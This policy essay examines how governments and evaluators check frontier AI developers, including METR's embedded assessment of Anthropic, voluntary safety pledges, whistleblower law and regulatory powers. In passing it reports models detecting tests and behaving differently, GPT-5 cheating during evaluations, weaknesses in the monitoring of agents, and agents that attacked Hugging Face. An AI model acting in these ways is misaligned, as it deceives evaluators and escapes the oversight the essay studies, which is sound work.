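For 41 attempts, *p* is about 7%. The test shows that K3 was far worse than the American models, but it can't rule out a success rate of 7%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 97% chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries. If the same obstacle stopped K3 every time, the attempts were not independent, and the 41 failures are even weaker evidence that its success rate is low.

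The result also applies only to the tasks tested. A regulator that had tested K3.1 Pro only on writing exploits, the skill Moonshot deliberately weakened, could have missed how good it was at attacking networks.

Testers often compare models with people, because a raw score means little by itself. METR's time horizon does this with task length, usually for a success rate of 50%, though Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also shows it for 80%. A simple formula for the chance of success is

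p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only two and a half hours at 80%. Which figure matters depends on the danger. A hacker who can try again after each failure may be content with 50%, while a company that leaves an agent to run its experiments overnight needs more. The choice of people matters too. If the testers time engineers who have never seen the code before, the tasks take longer and the model's horizon looks more impressive.

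Tests of research ability are often very small. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, METR gave it an unpublished machine learning problem with five key insights to find. According to *METR*, a web page that summarises the evaluation, Mythos Preview found four and the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. If each insight counts as a separate trial, two equally able models would show a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour by chance up to about 17% of the time. METR also noted that Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, and these observations may be more useful than the score.

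A tester's effort can reverse a result. A tester who had accepted DeepSeek V4 Pro's first refusal of a hacking task would have recorded a failure. Companies can also run their own models with far more compute than an outside tester can afford, so a cheap test will understate what the model can do in-house. A good test report should therefore give the number of attempts, the tools, the compute used for each task and any extra training.

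The model may also realise it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need to see a model's internal calculations as well as its answers, which is called white-box access. They can then look for the internal pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the first result was misleading. Apollo notes that testers used this kind of technique on Mythos Preview.

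Without that access, testers have to rely partly on the developer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the result as reassuring on that point, though the search also found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading, which raised METR's confidence, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for the answers.

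Tests can also become too easy. LessWrong user wunan complains that a model scored near the maximum on all of its developer's AI research tests, which left very little evidence against a rapid speed-up in research. Once a model passes every test, a regulator can no longer rely on the tests for reassurance and has to look at how the model is affecting the company's research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

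METR tried to detect dangerous capabilities inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It had reviewed the company's risk reports for a year, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but those reviews mainly checked arguments Anthropic had already written. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that one such report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Part of the report's evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

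METR made its own measurement for the new study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and the company showed it training metrics, compute figures, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called the access unprecedented, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

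The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

speed-up = (points per year since October 2025) ÷ (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less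 than other companies do.

Most of the METR team settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published numbers are good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace has doubled. METR says its estimate also drew on evidence it could not publish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. That interpretation does not fit the data once unreleased internal models are included. An agency that tested only released models would therefore have had good reason to think that the pace had not lastingly changed.

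METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guesses that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR does not think AI can yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers described early signs of this.

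### From faster progress to faster researchers

A doubling of overall progress implies that individual researchers have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out from public information in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them g_C and g_M. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total growth doubles, efficiency has to supply all of the increase. Its growth must then rise by a factor of

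2 + g_C / g_M

This factor is 3 if efficiency used to provide half of all progress, and 2.5 if it provided two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computer time for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output varies with the square root of each. If computer time grows as before, labour has to become four to nine times as productive to make output two to three times what it would otherwise be. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

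The labour productivity gain needed to raise efficiency growth 2.5-fold depends heavily on how much weight labour has. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, labour must become about four times as productive if its weight is 70%, and about 21 times as productive if its weight is 30%. Outsiders have less information and can conclude even less. In July, Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

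### Access without legal power

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

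McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument against publishing the details when Chinese developers are only four to eight months behind, since an account of how Anthropic sped up its research would be as useful to them as to American developers. But a government could read the evidence in confidence. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, made the same point after Anthropic refused his request for the full report. On 4 December, he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

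The study still revealed information that Anthropic's publications had obscured. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

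METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. A rival at the near end of the four-to-eight-month range could have caught up with those models by then. To act on such a warning, a regulator needs to receive it within days, which requires staff at the company or a direct feed of its data.

Voluntary access can produce good evidence, probably better than what California has obtained from OpenAI by subpoena. But Anthropic decided when to let METR in, which requests to grant and what the public could read. A company with something to hide could have declined the study.

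### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators embedded in a company would have permanent access to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company admit a team of them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026),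 dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

As written, these terms are stricter than those for the November study, which allowed the removal of anything non-public. But the model architecture category could still cover much of what a reader would need to check a claim about faster research.

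People who stay at a company can notice what a questionnaire would miss, because they can follow a model through training and talk to staff who are worried about it. Even a short visit can help. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. The November study took about 27 person-weeks of METR's time, which would be a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. But there is a shortage of people who understand frontier training and don't already work for a developer.

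Both Amodei and Anthropic compare the scheme to banking, where American regulators keep resident examiners at the largest banks. Bank examiners have powers that METR lacks, since a bank can't refuse them entry and their agency can order it to change its conduct. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research centre GovAI, Wills argues more generally that supervision may be the best way to control the risks of frontier AI without stifling innovation.

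Even with those powers, supervision can fail. In the spring of 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) notes that the post-mortems contrasted the amount of supervisory activity with the failure to identify and deal with the risks that sank the banks. PwC advises banks, which have an interest in lighter examinations, but it seems right that access to an AI company would also be of little use if examiners looked at the wrong things or nobody acted on what they found.

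Evaluators can also become too close to the company, a problem economists call regulatory capture. They share an office with its staff, come from the same small profession and may want jobs there. During this period of close cooperation, one member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the study. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

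These safeguards reduce evaluators' dependence on the company for money more than their dependence on it for access. A law could give evaluators a right of entry, so the company could not retaliate by shutting them out. It could also have a public agency choose and pay them, move them between companies every year or two, and bar them from working for a developer for some time afterwards. Each of these rules would make it harder to recruit people who know the technology well.

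### Whistleblowers

A company can mislead a visiting evaluator more easily than its own staff, who know which model they are using and what it can do. Sometimes it is enough for staff to raise a concern internally. Ortutay reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns its researchers had raised. When managers ignore such concerns, employees who go to the authorities need some protection.

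California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier AI developers since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

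SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the pretraining team who sees an alarming result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and may not help if the danger is legal. Doubling the speed of AI research, for example, breaks no law, and an employee reporting it under SB 53 would have to connect it to a specific catastrophe. SB 53's protections also exclude contractors and embedded evaluators employed by other organizations.

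The rules also vary from place to place. In January METR published a guide for lab staff covering SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors in every state and stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights.

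## What company promises can and cannot replace

METR's evaluators are working inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let them in, and many other checks on American developers also depend on promises. Governments like promises because no new law is needed and companies can act on them within weeks. Critics often argue that companies keep a promise while it is easy to keep, and that competition makes it hard to keep just when it matters. They add that outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its promise, and that the company can always rewrite it.

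An inequality makes the argument more precise. A company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will keep a promise as long as

C < B + q × S

where C is the cost of keeping the promise, B is what the company gains by keeping it (goodwill, say, or better recruits), q is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and S is what the company would lose if they did.

Suppose a company has promised to delay any model whose safeguards aren't ready. Keeping its word is worth $0.5 billion, and breaking it carries a 50% chance of exposure, which would cost $4 billion. The company therefore keeps the promise only if the delay costs less than $2.5 billion. With no rival near, a delay might cost $1 billion, and the company keeps the promise. If a competitor is about to launch, the delay might cost $5 billion, and the company breaks it. Even certain exposure would raise the threshold only to $4.5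 billion. A company that rewrites the promise before breaking it also reduces the cost of exposure. Executives may keep a promise out of conviction, which this calculation ignores, so companies' record of keeping promises matters more than the calculation.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

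The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because the average can't exceed 21% if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators.) When a foreign rival is close, weight security is probably the most important of the eight commitments, because the rival could close the gap at once by stealing the weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

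This pattern would fit companies keeping the easy promises and neglecting the harder ones, but a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and doing so in detail could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises. It is much better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had, since the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. The study also can't show how much of the good behaviour would have happened without the promises.

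At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a bolder promise. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy any model whose risk it couldn't keep below them. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, not including Zhipu.

Publishing safety information was the easy part of the Seoul pledge to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The companies had not agreed on anyone to judge compliance, so nobody could settle the dispute.

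### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-known promise to stop was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

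This worked for a while. To meet its own standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 and reports that the cost to the company was reasonable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that contains no unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the federal government put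 competitiveness first. The safeguards for the highest levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale of security for model weights and describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

The main argument against unilateral commitments is about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

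That reasoning may well be right for a single company, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had kept the promise at the level where doing so was manageable, and withdrew it before reaching the levels where it might not be. In its favour, it withdrew the promise openly. It says it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose.

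The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level. Anthropic's own plan is to research better security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports with outside review. It does not promise to stop if it can't make the strong case. The threshold is no longer remote, since in August Anthropic privately estimated its own speed-up from AI at a factor of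 just below two.

Anthropic has retained some commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are doing the same. Its published goals for safety work are "not hard commitments", though it says it will grade itself on them publicly and try not to lower them merely because it has missed them. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May. Revisions can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it, but an inspector would have had to work with four different texts in about three months.

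Many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless. Accusing Anthropic of bad faith goes too far, since it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But a government would be right to treat any AI company's safety commitments as worthless, because a promise with that clause was never going to survive competition.

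The criticism revived just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center specifically accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

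The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", which is unfair because the company announced the change and explained it at length. Amodei also disputes the lobbying charge over California's SB 53, and says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they are very unlikely to all want the pause restored. But they share a distrust of how Anthropic uses its reputation for safety. The share sale makes that distrust more reasonable, because a company with public shareholders has more people to answer to when a delay costs money.

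### The promises of autumn 2026

In September Amodei said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his new three-step plan, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

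Anthropic has committed only to the first step, and Amodei's plan sets no maximum speed for the evaluators to check. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. In July, staff at leading developers had likewise asked for government help with the tools that pacing would require.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. American companies probably can't gain that much time alone. If Chinese developers keep their present pace, they will reach any given capability four to eight months after the Americans would have reached it without slowing down. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on chips, which could lengthen that lag.

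In November, Amodei (2026) moved from promises towards law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a broader but vaguer promise. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically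 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor can begin by learning how a company works, but until the standards exist it can only check the company against rules that the company wrote. Because the companies do the hiring, an auditor also has a reason to be lenient. A regulator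 will be able to see on 1 January whether each company has an auditor, but it will take much longer to find out whether the auditor is any good.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company can decide that outside testing of a model is not appropriate without breaking its promise. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, so the call does nothing about the rivalry that discourages restraint. The shared alerts could still be useful, and might have cleared up the confusion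 over the Hugging Face attack sooner.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies that are afraid to pause alone could agree to pause together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release models later or make them less capable looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, which courts treat severely. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

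Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, less than a week after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

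The case looks weak on those facts alone, because several companies can hold the same opinion, and even act on it, without having agreed to anything. But companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, so even a weak case gives their lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting with competitors. Conditional promises also carry legal risk. Anthropic's offer to follow stricter rules if its competitors do the same is sensible safety policy, but a hostile lawyer might call it an invitation to collude.

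Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published experts' answers to the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance seems sufficient for talks about testing methods or incidents, which competitors can usually hold legally if they don't discuss prices or release plans. It would not be enough for an agreement on pace, because it tells companies what the government will leave alone but does not stop lawsuits from private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers. A broad exemption would let the largest companies decide together how fast AI should improve, and they might well choose a pace that suited them and hurt smaller rivals. The safest legal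 route is for Congress to set the limit itself, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby for such a statute together, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government. Without a law, companies are least able to promise a common slowdown, even though that promise would do the most to remove competitive pressure.

### What promises have achieved

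Companies sometimes make expensive sacrifices for safety, although the argument against promises would predict that they never do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a debate from October in which AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including using strict biological filters, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

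Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes the others to copy it. When recruits join Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence beyond his anecdotes, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later built similar filters against biological weapons.

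The strategy works best for a company in the lead, as Amodei admits, and staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House signing that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this and two other matters better. A company that believes it must lead in order to do good will find reasons not to pause when a rival is about to overtake it.

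A better argument for promises is that they can take effect quickly. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in mid-September, and METR had started work on those terms by 15 October. Congress could not have passed a law in a month. Lawmakers can also copy what companies do voluntarily. Anthropic and GovAI both credit company frameworks with helping to shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. SB 53 took effect more than two years after Anthropic's first policy, and by then companies had shown that they could write such documents without much difficulty. Lawmakers mostly adopted the duty to assess risks and publish a framework, which was also the less burdensome part of what Anthropic had promised.

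### Promises that help a checker

In the inequality, a promise is useful if it raises q, the chance of discovering a breach. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that three companies agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release. That promise gives CAISI models to examine, and CAISI would notice if a company stopped sending them. The promise to admit embedded evaluators works the same way, though METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company can still keep from the public.

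The wording of a promise also affects whether anyone can check it. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, fit the particular company's business and allow the public to verify them. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "test models thoroughly before internal use". A promise to observe the waiting period that Amodei suggested for AI research is far easier to check, because any access logged before the period ends is a breach. The company could still rewrite that promise, but only in public. Requiring 90 days' notice before a company weakens any commitment would give a regulator time to respond.

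A promise displaces verification when officials accept it instead of evidence. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents involving hacking by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, an explanation it later walked back. A legislator who relied on the letter would have been misinformed until then. Secrecy makes this worse. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. While the framework stays confidential, the public can't tell whether a company that passed a review met a demanding standard or an easy one. The White House Accord could do similar harm if Congress treated the hiring of auditors as a reason not to legislate before anyone knew what the auditors had found or whether they could publish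 it.

Karpf compares voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison is a little harsh on METR, which Anthropic does not pay, but he is right that evaluators are a weak check on a company without the legal backing a bank examiner has.

Company promises are weakest as a basis for dealing with China. If Washington asked Beijing to restrain its developers in return for American restraint, Chinese officials would want to know what was restraining the American companies. A policy that a company revised four times between February and May would not reassure them, and American officials would be foolish to accept a similar policy from Moonshot.

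## Penalties and stop orders at home

A law restrains a company better than a promise does only if the government can punish a breach or stop it. American and European governments have, or are considering, six kinds of power over frontier developers. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Power | What officials need first | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A company that the law covers | When reports fall due | California's SB 53 |
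| Audit | Access to records and staff | After months of work | Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 |
| Fine | Proof of a breach that will survive in court | Months or years after the breach | SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act |
| Approval before release | Test results | Before customers get the model, though staff may already be using it | MONITOR Act (proposed) |
| Approval before training | A plan for the run | Before the model exists | SAFE AI Act (proposed), in part |
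| Order to stop a run or cut off computing | A finding of serious danger | Within days | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |

Stop orders and licensing differ in who benefits when the evidence is unclear. Kimi K3's 41 failures in the browser test were still compatible with a success rate of 7%. If an American model produced that result, an official who had to prove it dangerous would struggle to justify a stop order. Under a licensing regime, the official could simply withhold approval until the company proved the model safe. Licensing is therefore much easier to use than a stop order, but also much more likely to hold up a harmless model.

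Before training, a regulator can review only a plan, so in practice it would be licensing the company. A 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal took this approach. It would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to register with an independent body and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing at the time.

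### State and European law

The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

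Fines under these laws are small. The RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation. TensorFeed, a minor website, gives the same figure for each violation of SB 53, which only the state attorney general can enforce.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

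The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can only take a model off the European market, so it can't stop a company in San Francisco from training the model or using it for research.

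California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is the most prominent American case so far. The state filed it 17 weeks after OpenAI learned that the agents were its own, which is almost enough time for a Chinese developer four months behind to catch up. A judgment could take years. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so they can't have produced any penalties yet.

California may soon seek powers beyond fines. On 18 November the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's trade blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists the recommendations among three current proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns.

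### The June export controls

The federal government has already used export controls to take frontier models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access. Export controls are meant to restrict supply to foreigners, but a service open to anyone can't easily screen them out, which is presumably why Americans lost access too. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this use of the controls unprecedented. Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump had signed an executive order with a clause ruling out mandatory licensing of new models.

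On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed it by about 12 days. The government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, but its compliance is the best evidence so far that the threat of a stop order changes what companies do.

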